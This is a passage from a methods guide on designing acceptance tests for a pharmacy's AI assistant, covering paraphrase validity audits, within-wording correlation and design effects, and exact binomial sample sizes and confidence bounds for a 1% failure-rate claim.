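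Real filters can be skewed in this way. Chataigner and colleagues screened out unnatural sentences using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Together, their filters rejected 24% of the valid paraphrases in African American English, compared with 9% of those that only changed prepositions. The perplexity check rejected more of the valid dialect paraphrases than any other filter, and the researchers suspect that the model behind it is biased against the dialect. The word-overlap rule of Faghih and colleagues excludes wordings that are almost identical to the seed. Customers may type those more than any others, so the pharmacy should leave that rule out.

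The generator also needs a rule for what to do after a rejection. Chataigner and colleagues kept the original sentence whenever no paraphrase passed, which gives the originals extra weight. The pharmacy could instead start again with a new random seed. Either rule defines a legitimate distribution if the pharmacy fixes it in advance and records it with the rest of the claim.

The model under test should not judge which wordings are equivalent. A model that misunderstands a wording may reject it as a paraphrase and would also have answered it wrongly, so the filter would remove wordings that cause failures. Chataigner and colleagues excluded their generators from the models they tested. Faghih and colleagues did not, and GPT-4.1-mini answered questions that it had reworded and screened.

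They did, however, repeat the GSM8K analysis using only the wordings that GPT-5 also accepted. The share of questions on which GPT-4.1-mini's original and majority verdicts differed fell from 2.66% to 1.35%, while Llama-3-8B's fell only from 13.68% to 13.10%. Perhaps half of GPT-4.1-mini's apparent inconsistency came from paraphrases that had changed the question. But the stricter filter may also have removed valid wordings that were hard, and the published rates are not enough to tell how much each effect contributed. When a system's failure rate is low, the choice of filter can change the measured rate by about a factor of two.

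### How often paraphrasing changes the meaning

In an early count of invalid paraphrases, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024, *State of What Art?*) had GPT-3.5-Turbo rephrase the instructions for 25 language tasks. An annotator checked all of the roughly 5,000 paraphrases and found 10% invalid on a benchmark of simple word tasks and 16% on a benchmark of harder reasoning tasks. On the word tasks, 4% were invalid when the model described the task and then wrote the instructions in one call, but 21% were invalid when the researchers split the work into three calls.

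Chataigner and colleagues later had people annotate 4,452 paraphrases by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The valid share ranged from 33% to 92%, but these figures need unpacking. A paraphrase was valid only if it made the requested kind of change and no other, sounded natural, and kept the meaning. For an acceptance test, the last criterion matters most. Multiplying the invalid share by the share of errors that concerned meaning gives the percentage of paraphrases whose meaning changed:

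| Kind of change | GPT-4o: valid | GPT-4o: meaning changed | DeepSeek: valid | DeepSeek: meaning changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositions | 82% | 2% | 65% | 2% |
| Synonyms | 77% | 9% | 62% | 20% |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 33% | 21% | 39% | 11% |
| Formal style | 92% | 2% | 89% | 4% |
| African American English | 72% | 0% | 76% | 1% |

Changing one word can change a sentence's meaning. When a candidate "for a software company" became one "from a software company", it was no longer clear who was hiring. The automatic filters removed only some of the invalid paraphrases. Of the paraphrases that passed the filters, 93% of the formal ones were valid, but only 43% of those that switched between active and passive voice were.

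Rewording a question about paracetamol can change its meaning. "How much paracetamol can I take at once?" is about a single dose, while "How much paracetamol is dangerous?" is about poisoning. Replacing "paracetamol" with "Tylenol" makes the American label relevant. Automatic checks can catch some of these changes. Chen and colleagues rejected any variant that lost a number from the original, which would keep "500 mg" in the question. They also had a language model check whether any correct answer to one version would be correct for the other, and the pharmacy's auditors can use the same criterion.

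A narrow question of this kind also helps people agree. Two of the researchers independently judged whether 120 variants kept the original intent and agreed on every one, but they agreed on only 80% when asked whether a person might have typed the text. Agreement also varied among Chataigner and colleagues' annotators, who often disagreed about synonyms, mostly over whether a sentence sounded natural.

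Evidence that paraphrases are valid in one language is weak evidence that they are valid in another. For *PTEB*, a benchmark that generates fresh paraphrases each time it runs, Frank and Afli (2025) had people rate the similarity of originals and paraphrases from 0 to 5 in eight languages. The average was 4.05, but only 70% of pairs in Hausa and 84% in French scored at least 3. In an initial comparison of three generators, the one that changed the most words tended to cause the largest drops in the tested models' scores. Measured performance therefore depends on the choice of generator, even when all the paraphrases look acceptable.

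Without an audit, invalid paraphrases are hard to notice. Lunardi and colleagues did no manual check, and say that one is needed. They inferred that their paraphrases were sound partly because the number of distinct answers models gave to a question rose steadily as more paraphrases were added. But that number would also rise if some paraphrases changed the question's meaning.

### What 5% invalid wordings do to a 1% claim

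Suppose 5% of the test wordings ask for something other than the maximum daily dose. Let p be the average failure rate on the valid wordings and g the rate on the invalid ones. The test then measures

m = 0.95p + 0.05g.

If the invalid wordings never produce a failure, they make the measured failure rate lower than the rate on valid wordings. The question about a single dose could have this effect, since the correct answer, 1 gram, is below the limit in the failure rule. A measured rate of 1% then corresponds to a rate of 1.05% on valid wordings. To support the 1% claim, the tester must show that m is below 0.95%, which takes 314 draws without a failure instead of 299.

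The harm is much greater if the invalid wordings often produce failures. An answer to the question about dangerous amounts may mention 10 grams, and a careless judge could record this as a maximum above 4 grams. If g is 20%, the invalid wordings add one percentage point to m. An assistant that fails only 0.1% of the time on valid wordings has a measured failure rate of about 1.1%, and its chance of passing the 299-draw test falls from 74% to 4%. If g is 100%, even an assistant that never fails on valid wordings has a measured failure rate of 5% and almost no chance of passing.

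So a few invalid wordings hardly make a bad assistant more likely to pass, but they can easily make a good one fail. The pharmacy can't simply subtract 5 percentage points from the measured rate, because g is unknown.

For a test of this size, the pharmacy can afford to have people check every wording. Frank and Afli paid raters $0.25 per pair of sentences. At that price, having two raters check each of the 299 wordings would cost about $150, though the pharmacy may prefer to pay more for pharmacists. A larger test might check only a random sample. If 59 randomly chosen wordings are all valid, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all wordings are invalid. This statement and the one about failures can each be wrong 5% of the time, so the tester can be at least 90% confident that both are right.

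### Judging meaning before seeing any answers

Testers should audit the paraphrases before the assistant answers them. Otherwise, they will be tempted to recheck the wordings that the assistant got wrong but not the ones it got right, and almost any wording can seem ambiguous after a wrong answer. For example, a tester could call "How much paracetamol can I have in a day?" ambiguous because it doesn't say that the person is an adult.

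Suppose the tester finds a reason to discard half of the failures and replaces them with new draws. An assistant with a true failure rate p then appears to have a rate of

0.5p / (1 − 0.5p).

At p = 1%, the apparent rate is 0.5%, which raises the chance of passing the 299-draw test from 5% to 22%, even if the tester acts in good faith.

Most of the error comes from letting a failure influence whether a wording is judged valid. Suppose 5% of wordings are invalid, and the tester discards an invalid wording only after a failure and never discards a valid one. A failure rate of 1% on valid wordings will then appear as a rate between 0.95% and 1%. That error is small, but only if the tester judges a wording just as strictly after a failure as before it.

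Screening paraphrases by another model's answers can cause a milder version of the same bias. When Chen and colleagues built one of their test sets, they dropped any question that a model refused to answer. If the pharmacy did this with wordings, it might remove those that mention pain or taking too much, which its own assistant may also handle badly.

The pharmacy can avoid the problem by working in a fixed order. It draws the wordings, and two auditors who have seen no answers independently judge whether each one expresses the request. A third auditor settles disagreements. The generator replaces the rejected wordings, the auditors check the replacements, and the pharmacy then freezes the list. The assistant receives no wordings until the list is frozen.

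If someone notices a flawed wording after that, it stays in the count, and the pharmacy can describe the flaw in its report. If the flaw seems to affect many wordings, the auditors can review the whole list again under a clarified rule, but they must not know which wordings failed.

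## How many wordings, and how many answers to each

Before drawing its wordings, the pharmacy has to decide how many it needs and how many answers to collect for each. A thousand answers could come from 1,000 wordings answered once, or from 20 wordings answered 50 times each. The second plan takes less work because people check only 20 wordings, but it can give much weaker evidence about the average failure rate.

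### One answer to each wording

An answer to a newly drawn wording fails with probability p = Σ D(w) f(w), the average failure rate. Suppose the tester draws n wordings independently and collects one answer to each. For two draws, the probability that both answers fail is

Σ Σ D(w) D(v) f(w) f(v) = [Σ D(w) f(w)] × [Σ D(v) f(v)] = p × p.

The sum factors in the same way for any number of draws and any pattern of passes and failures, so the outcomes are independent. The number of failures is therefore exactly binomial, however unevenly the failures fall across wordings.

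This result covers the whole procedure, including the draw of the wordings. For a fixed list of wordings, the number of failures varies less than the binomial distribution implies. That would matter for a claim about those wordings alone, but the pharmacy's claim is about all the wordings its generator can produce.

### What repeated answers are worth

Now suppose the tester draws k wordings and collects m answers to each. Every outcome, scored 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, has variance p(1 − p). Two answers to different wordings are independent. Two answers to the same wording have covariance ρp(1 − p), where ρ is the within-wording correlation:

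ρ = Var(f(W)) / (p(1 − p)).

The number of failures among the m answers to one wording has a variance made up of m single variances and m(m − 1) covariances. Adding this up over k wordings and dividing by (km)² gives the variance of the observed failure rate:

Var = p(1 − p)/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance the estimate would have if all km answers were independent. Statisticians call the second factor the *design effect*. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent answers that would estimate p with the same precision.

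With 20 wordings, 50 answers each and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 1,000 answers are worth about 64 independent ones. Most of that value comes from the first few answers to each wording:

| Answers to each of 20 wordings | Total answers | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 60 | 38 |
| 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| No limit | No limit | 67 |

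The ceiling exists because one wording can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent answers, however often the tester repeats it.

Losses of this size occur in practice. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 2,400 answers from prompts it sent about 20 times each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, ran 225 short scenarios 30 times each at temperature 0 and got nearly identical results every time. Treating the 6,750 runs as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

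The same arithmetic applies to wordings that share an origin. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that benchmark writers often produce prompts from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of only 0.1 within families, the design effect is 3.4. The pharmacy's generator picks one of its twenty seed questions at random for each draw, so 1,000 wordings are 1,000 independent draws from that generator. But if the pharmacy wanted its claim to cover other seed questions its staff might have supplied, it would have a sample of only twenty seeds.

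### Twenty wordings without a failure

Repeating a few wordings is most dangerous when the test finds no failures. Take the all-or-nothing assistant described earlier, which always fails on 1% of wordings. A random sample of 20 wordings has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of including none of that 1%, and collecting 50 answers to each wording does not change that. With 1,000 wordings, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000.

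| Assistant, average failure rate 1% | ρ | No failure in 20 wordings × 50 answers | No failure in 1,000 wordings × 1 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every wording fails 1% of the time | 0 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Patchy: a tenth of wordings fail 10% of the time | 0.09 | 12% | 0.004% |
| All-or-nothing: 1% of wordings always fail | 1 | 82% | 0.004% |

A tester who knows nothing about ρ can still get a valid upper confidence bound from the 20 wordings. A wording with failure rate f produces m passes in a row with probability (1 − f)ᵐ, which is never more than 1 − f. Averaged over the draw, a wording therefore survives with probability at most 1 − p, and k wordings all survive with probability at most (1 − p)ᵏ. Setting this equal to 5% for k = 20 gives

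p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 13.9%.

For the all-or-nothing assistant, the survival probability is exactly (1 − p)ᵏ, so improving this bound requires an assumption about how failures are distributed. A tester who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would report a bound of 0.3%.

Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the wording failure rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.3, that model gives a bound of 1.9%. A possible compromise is to put the effective sample size of 64 into the binomial formula, which gives 4.6%. Kaur advises against this because the design effect corrects a variance, and an effective sample size is not a number of trials.

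| What the tester assumes about the 1,000 passes | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| All answers are independent | 0.3% |
| ρ = 0.3, and wording failure rates follow a beta distribution | 1.9% |
| The answers are worth 64 independent ones | 4.6% |
| Nothing beyond the random draw of 20 wordings | 13.9% |

The two middle rows need a value of ρ from outside the test, because when every answer passes, the results have no variation from which to estimate it. A value measured on another model or request may be wrong for this one, so an acceptance test should rely on the last row.

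If a test with repeated answers produces failures, a tester can count a wording as failed when any of its m answers fails, and apply the ordinary binomial bound to the k wordings. A wording is at least as likely to produce a failure in m answers as in one, so an upper bound on the share of failed wordings is also an upper bound on p, though often a loose one.

Reports do not always specify which of these rates they give. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur examines, described four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five responses sampled per prompt. Counting by prompt gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Kaur objects that users receive responses rather than prompts, and that the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Kaur is right, but if the card counted a prompt whenever any of its five responses was harmful, the upper limit of 3.09% also holds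 for responses.

### When repeated answers pay

Repeating a wording makes sense when new wordings are expensive. Let a checked wording cost c_w and a judged answer cost c_a, so that the whole test costs k(c_w + m·c_a). Multiplying this by the variance formula removes k and leaves an expression in m alone, which is smallest at

m = √[ (c_w / c_a) × (1 − ρ)/ρ ].

Suppose two people check each wording, at $0.25 per person, and an answer costs $0.02 to generate and judge automatically. A wording then costs 25 times as much as an answer. With ρ = 0.3, the best number of answers per wording, m, is √(25 × 0.7/0.3), or about 8. It would be about 28 if ρ were 0.03, and between one and two if ρ were 0.9.

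This optimum minimises the variance of the estimated failure rate. It does nothing for the bound after a test without failures, which depends on the number of wordings. Here are three ways to spend $156:

| Answers per wording | Wordings | Answers | Effective sample size (ρ = 0.3) | Bound after no failures, with no assumption about ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 0.99% |
| 8 | 236 | 1,888 | 609 | 1.3% |
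| 50 | 104 | 5,200 | 331 | 2.8% |

The pharmacy should choose the first plan because only that plan can support its 1% claim, even though the plan with eight answers per wording estimates the failure rate with half the variance.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) apply the same formula to programming benchmarks, where the expensive item is a new problem with a reliable check. They ran 16 models on 99 recent problems, five times with each of two prompts. For the typical model, repeated runs were worthwhile only if a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five runs were optimal only if it cost about 88 times as much.

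The correlation between runs of the same problem was between 0.59 and 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems, so repetition had little variation to average out. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model. A tester who pooled all the runs as if they were independent would get an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for those 99 problems. These correlations come from differences in difficulty between problems. Wordings of a single request may differ much less, so the pharmacy can't assume the same numbers apply to them.

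A second reason to repeat each wording is that the claim may be about individual wordings, as was the earlier share claim, which needed 59 answers to each of 314 wordings.

The third reason is to estimate ρ, which is impossible with only one answer per wording. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half of their problems predicted the correlation on the other half with an average error of about 0.1. Estimating ρ is much harder when failures are rare. With an average failure rate of 1% and ρ = 0.3, a pilot of 300 wordings with two answers each would produce about six failures, and only about one wording would fail twice.

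Waiting until the test is over and then resending only the wordings that failed takes fewer queries. A wording that has failed once fails again with an average probability of p + ρ(1 − p), which is close to ρ when p is small. If nearly all the new answers fail, the assistant has trouble with particular wordings, but if nearly all pass, the failures were mostly chance in sampling. These extra answers help the developers find the fault but do not count towards the verdict.

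### How much of the variation comes from wording

The value ρ = 0.3 was only an example. Several studies have compared repeated answers to one wording with answers to different wordings, and their results imply values of ρ from below 0.2 to nearly 1.

Agreement rates give a rough estimate of ρ. Two answers to the same wording differ in verdict with probability 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), and answers to two independently drawn wordings differ with probability 2p(1 − p), so ρ is one minus the ratio of the first rate to the second. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 gave the same answer on 93.7% of identical repeats and 85.7% of equivalent prompts. Its disagreement rates of 6.3% and 14.3% imply a ρ of about 0.56. The other five models range from about 0.18 for Qwen3.5-9B to 0.70 for GPT-4.1, and the models that agreed most often on identical repeats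 tend to have the highest values. These figures are approximate because each comparison used the original prompt and one equivalent instead of two random wordings, and pooled many questions.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction. The scores varied far more across paraphrases of the instruction, with an average standard deviation of 0.52, than across ten repeats of the same call, where the average was 0.09. Repeated sampling therefore accounts for about 3% of the variance across paraphrases.

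Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, made the same comparison for 25 language models acting as judges of other texts. They sent each of 880 items with two differently worded instructions, and sent each version twice. On all four tasks, rewording the instruction reduced agreement more than repeating it did. The difference was largest when the judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. They warn against reading much into a small difference when a judge is erratic, because its answers to the same wording already disagree so often that rewording can't reduce agreement much further. They set aside results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time.

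The correlation also depends on temperature. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.6-27B as a judge on 40 items with 48 prompts each. When they lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, the component of disagreement due to repeated calls fell from 0.354 to 0.006, while the component due to wording rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Wording's share of the two combined rose from 3% to 90%.

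For example, suppose one prompt makes the model lean slightly towards answer A and another towards B. At a high temperature, the model gives each answer about half the time on both prompts, so repeated answers vary a lot and the two prompts look alike. At temperature 0, the model always gives the answer it leans towards, so all the variation lies between prompts. The pharmacy therefore has to measure ρ at the temperature its customers will get. If that temperature is low, repeating a wording will probably add very little information.

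With only a few answers per wording, chance alone makes wordings look different. The same researchers sent Qwen identical prompts under different labels, with two calls each. The uncorrected estimate of the wording effect was 0.041, although the true value was zero. Subtracting the variation expected from repeated sampling alone brought the estimate to −0.005. Without this correction, the wording effect appeared constant as the temperature fell, because its real increase offset the decrease in sampling error.

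In studies of whole benchmarks, results also vary with the choice of questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats benchmark questions as draws from a larger, unseen population. Later researchers have measured how much each source of variation contributes. For example, *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the shares due to questions, prompt changes and repeated runs.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) breaks down the variance of average scores on two benchmarks by source. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and all the prompt terms together for 2.7%. Average accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge model accounted for the largest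 share, 43.8%, and repeated sampling for less than 0.5%.

Messing also compared ways of using a fixed budget on MMLU. Asking each question three times in the same words produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding new questions and, once those ran out, new prompt versions.

Wording can still matter to the pharmacy even though the share for prompts is small, because an effect that raises accuracy on one question and lowers it on another mostly cancels out in a benchmark average. The pharmacy is testing a single request, so only wording and repeated sampling contribute to the variation it measures. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) divide the variation in a model's responses into a share due to what the user wants, a share due to how the user phrases it, and a remainder. Within one request the first share is zero, and ρ corresponds to the second share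 divided by the sum of the second and third. Among the five Llama and Gemma models they tested, larger ones generally responded more to what the user wanted but were also more sensitive to phrasing.

A value of ρ measured on one model may not apply to another. In the plastic-bottle experiment, Haase and colleagues attributed 12% of the variation in originality to particular combinations of model and prompt, so a prompt that helped one model could help another less.

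Repeated answers are more useful for the common task of comparing two models on the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that much of the difference in difficulty between questions affects both models and cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other, which leaves repeated sampling as the larger source of noise in most cases. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing the models and averaging repeated answers reduced the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4. An acceptance test compares one system with a fixed threshold, so the differences in difficulty do not cancel.

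### Estimating the number of wordings from a pilot

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose a way to find out how many wordings a benchmark needs. They imagine the set of all variants of a benchmark's prompts that keep the meaning, including paraphrased instructions, different labels for the answer options and changes in spacing. Each variant gives the model a score. A sample of n variants is *reliable* if the mean and the variance of its scores both come close to the values over all variants. In symbols, for each of these two quantities μ,

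P( |μ(sample) − μ(all variants)| > ε ) < δ.

The researchers suggest ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, so that each estimate is within 0.01 of the truth at least 90% of the time. If scores differ between variants with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the mean of n sampled variants has a standard deviation of 3/√n points. By a rough calculation, about 25 variants are then enough to estimate the mean this precisely.

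The standard deviation is unknown at the start, so the tester first runs a cheap reference model on 100 variants and treats the results as a stand-in for all variants. For each smaller n, the tester takes subsets of that size and records how much their means and variances differ from those of the full 100. The required number, n*, is the smallest n for which the 95th percentile of these deviations is at most ε. The tester then draws n* variants at random, runs every model on them and reports the spread of scores as well as the average.

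Lior and colleagues applied this to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok-3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) and SimpleQA. All five models' scores varied with the prompt, and the ranges often overlapped so much that a tester could pick a prompt to favour one model or another. The required number of variants depended on the model and the benchmark. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B needed at least as many variants as Llama-3.3-70B, which suggests that a tester can use a cheaper model to decide how many variants to run without choosing too few, at least within one family.

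The pilot of 100 can make n* too small. A subset of 90 variants contains most of the full 100, so its mean is bound to be close to the full set's mean, and at n = 100 the deviation is zero by construction. If a tester needed 100 variants to meet the standard for the mean, the procedure would return about 50, and if the tester needed 400, it would return about 80. An n* well below 100 is fairly trustworthy, but one near 100 means the pilot was too small.

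The pharmacy would also have to change two of the settings. ReliableEval treats all variants as equally likely, whereas the pharmacy's claim requires weighting each wording by its probability. A margin of 0.01 works for comparing models that score 50% and 53%, but if the pharmacy measured a 1% failure rate with that margin, the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 2%.

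## Sample size and the number of failures allowed

If the pharmacy collects one answer to each wording, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, so the pharmacy can work out in advance how many answers to collect and how many may fail. The calculations assume that the pharmacy collects every planned answer before deciding and that the judge makes no mistakes.

### Passing only without a failure

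An assistant with failure rate p gives n answers without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a threshold θ and a permitted chance of false acceptance α, the zero-failure test needs

(1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ α.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − θ), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − θ).

With θ = 1% and α = 5%, the right-hand side is 298.07, and rounding up gives the 299 answers used so far. Other thresholds and confidence levels need these numbers of answers:

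| Threshold | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Lowering the failure-rate threshold tenfold takes about ten times as many answers. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more, and it cuts the chance of false acceptance to a fifth.

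For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. The sample size at 95% confidence is therefore about 3/θ, and the upper confidence bound after n answers without a failure is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It is slightly conservative, giving a bound of 1.003% for 299 answers when the exact bound is 0.997%. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The entry of 59 is familiar in nuclear engineering. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, describe the practice of running a computer model of a reactor 59 times with varied inputs and taking the largest output as an upper limit for at least 95% of outputs, with 95% confidence. They think this gives too little protection. In a simulation with samples of 58, the largest value in the first sample was about 45, and 224 of 1,000 further samples contained a larger one. The formula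 is correct, but a 5% threshold allows one bad result in twenty, and people who hear "95% confidence" may expect more protection than that.

### The bound when some answers fail

If x of the n answers fail, the upper confidence bound is the failure rate U at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly α:

Σ C(n, k) Uᵏ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α, summed over k = 0, 1, …, x.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n answers fail. This is the one-sided *Clopper-Pearson bound*, published in 1934. When x = 0, only the term (1 − U)ⁿ remains, and the equation reduces to the zero-failure formula.

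The bound works because a higher failure rate makes x or fewer failures less likely. U therefore falls below the true rate p only when x is so low that, at rate p, the probability of x or fewer failures is less than α. Counts that low occur with probability less than α. The argument uses no approximation, so it holds for any sample size.

Finding U takes no trial and error. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, write it as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x, which a spreadsheet can compute. For 299 answers at 95% confidence:

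| Failures in 299 answers | Observed rate | Upper confidence bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.997% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

Many programs report a two-sided interval instead, which divides the 5% equally between its two ends. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of interval to bound how often a model answers one fixed prompt harmfully. After n answers with no failures, the interval's upper end is 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), or 1.23% for 299 answers. A tester who compared that figure with the 1% threshold would reject an assistant that had passed every time, and would need 368 answers without a failure to accept it. The two-sided interval suits a tester who also wants a lower limit on the failure rate, but testing the pharmacy's claim requires only the upper limit.

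### Why the textbook formula fails

Introductory courses teach a simpler bound based on the normal distribution. With observed rate r = x/n, it is

r + 1.645 × √[ r(1 − r)/n ].

When no answer fails, r and the square root are both zero, so the formula gives a bound of zero even for a sample of ten answers. For one failure in 299 answers, it gives 0.88%, which is below the threshold, although the exact bound is 1.6%. A pharmacy using this formula would pass the assistant with up to one failure in 299 answers, and its chance of accepting a system that fails 1% of the time would be 20% instead of 5%.

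A larger sample does not necessarily make the normal approximation reliable, because its accuracy depends on the expected number of failures. A system that fails on average once in 100,000 answers has an expected one failure in a test of 100,000, and a 37% chance of none. If there are none, the approximation gives an upper bound of zero on the failure rate, which is too low. *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) warns for this reason that the approximation can fall well short of its stated confidence on rare events, even with very large samples.

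*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) makes a similar case against normal-based intervals for small evaluations of language models. It also finds that the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, performs poorly. If a test has no failures, for example, every resample consists entirely of passes, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty.

Refined normal approximations are more accurate but can still be wrong when failure rates are near zero. Pál and Makai use one to tabulate how many runs must succeed to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, and their table accepts 108 successes in 110 runs. By the exact formula, a system that fails 5% of the time would pass this test 8.3% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed at that confidence level. Allowing two failures requires at least 124 runs. A spreadsheet can compute the exact answer, so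 there is little reason to approximate.

### Allowing one or two failures

The zero-failure test often rejects good systems. The pharmacy can make this less likely by taking a larger sample and raising the acceptance number c. For each c, it needs the smallest sample size n for which a system at the threshold has at most a 5% chance of producing c or fewer failures. For a 1% threshold, n is 473 answers if one failure is allowed and 628 if two are allowed.

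NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* describes how to compare such plans. The *operating characteristic* of a plan is the probability of passing, as a function of the true failure rate. NIST's example is a plan that inspects 52 items and allows three defects. It accepts 99.8% of lots that are 1% defective, 93% of lots that are 3% defective, and 11.5% of those that are 12% defective. The pharmacy's plans give:

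| True failure rate | 299 answers, no failures | 473 answers, up to 1 | 628 answers, up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.03% |

Each column can be plotted as a curve that starts at 100% for a perfect assistant and falls towards zero as the failure rate rises. The zero-failure curve drops steeply from the start, so that plan rejects even some very good assistants. The curves for larger plans stay high for longer, then fall more sharply and meet the zero-failure curve at the threshold. A perfect test would pass every assistant with a failure rate below the threshold and none above it, so its curve would drop vertically there, but only an unlimited sample could achieve that.

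The last two rows show that the plan allowing two failures is no more lenient than the others. All three plans have a 5% chance of accepting a system whose failure rate equals the threshold, and the largest plan is the least likely to accept one with a failure rate of 2%. The largest plan requires more checking, however. At $0.50 per wording, the checks by two people cost $314 instead of about $150. If the assistant gets through all 628 answers without a failure, the pharmacy can also report a stronger result, an upper bound of 0.48% on the failure rate.

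In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) argue for allowing no failures. They study software that estimates customers' ages at self-checkouts. They test it on people aged 12 to 17 and set the cut-off just above the highest age it estimates for any of them, so that no minor in the test gets through. In a simulation, the cut-off was 26.9 years with 600 minors but 25.1 with 1,500, because the smaller sample happened to contain one extreme estimate. Partly for that reason, 71% of adults could avoid a manual check with the smaller sample's cut-off, compared with 77% with the larger sample's.

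They accept that allowing a few failures would soften such effects, but object that it makes a pass ambiguous, because the allowed failures might be real errors by the software or the result of bad test items, such as blurred photographs. They would rather improve the test set and require a perfect score. The pharmacy's auditors already remove invalid wordings before the assistant answers any, so its allowance can serve only to keep a good assistant from failing by chance.

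Ivrissimtzis and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing the cut-off after seeing the results can make a system look more reliable than it is. The same is true of choosing the acceptance number after seeing the results. A tester who plans for 299 answers, sees one failure and then moves to the 473-answer plan gives the assistant a second chance to pass, which raises the probability of false acceptance above 5%.

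### Choosing a plan from two failure rates

To choose among the plans, the pharmacy needs a second failure rate besides the threshold: one so low that an assistant achieving it ought to pass. Call this rate p₁ and the threshold p₂. NIST sets one condition for each:

P(at most c failures, at rate p₁) ≥ 1 − (permitted chance of false rejection)

P(at most c failures, at rate p₂) ≤ permitted chance of false acceptance.

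The equations have no direct solution, but a short search finds the plan. Start with c = 0 and find the smallest n that meets the second condition. If that plan also meets the first condition, stop. If it does not, raise c by one and repeat. With both permitted chances at 5% and a threshold of 1%, the search gives:

| An assistant that should pass fails | Answers | Failures allowed | Its chance of passing |
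|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the time | 628 | 2 | 97% |
| 0.2% of the time | 913 | 4 | 96% |
| 0.5% of the time | about 3,140 | 22 | 95% |

The number of answers needed depends mainly on the ratio between the two failure rates. Distinguishing a rate of 0.5% from 1% takes about five times as many answers as distinguishing 0.1% from 1%. The plan with 299 answers and no failures allowed keeps the chance of false rejection to 5% only for assistants that fail less than about once in 5,800 answers.

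The threshold depends on how the assistant will be used and how much harm a failure could do, but p₁ depends on the failure rate the developers can achieve. If they estimate from their own practice runs that about one answer in a thousand fails, a test of 628 answers is sensible. If they estimate one in two hundred, the pharmacy has to choose between paying for a much larger test and first improving the assistant, which is probably the better use of the money.

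### When every requirement must be met

The pharmacy claims that fewer than 1% of answers give too high a maximum and that at least 90% give the label's maximum. It can test both claims on the same 299 answers by allowing none that give too high a maximum and up to 21 that fail to give the label's maximum. Running both tests at 5% each does not create a 10% chance of error.

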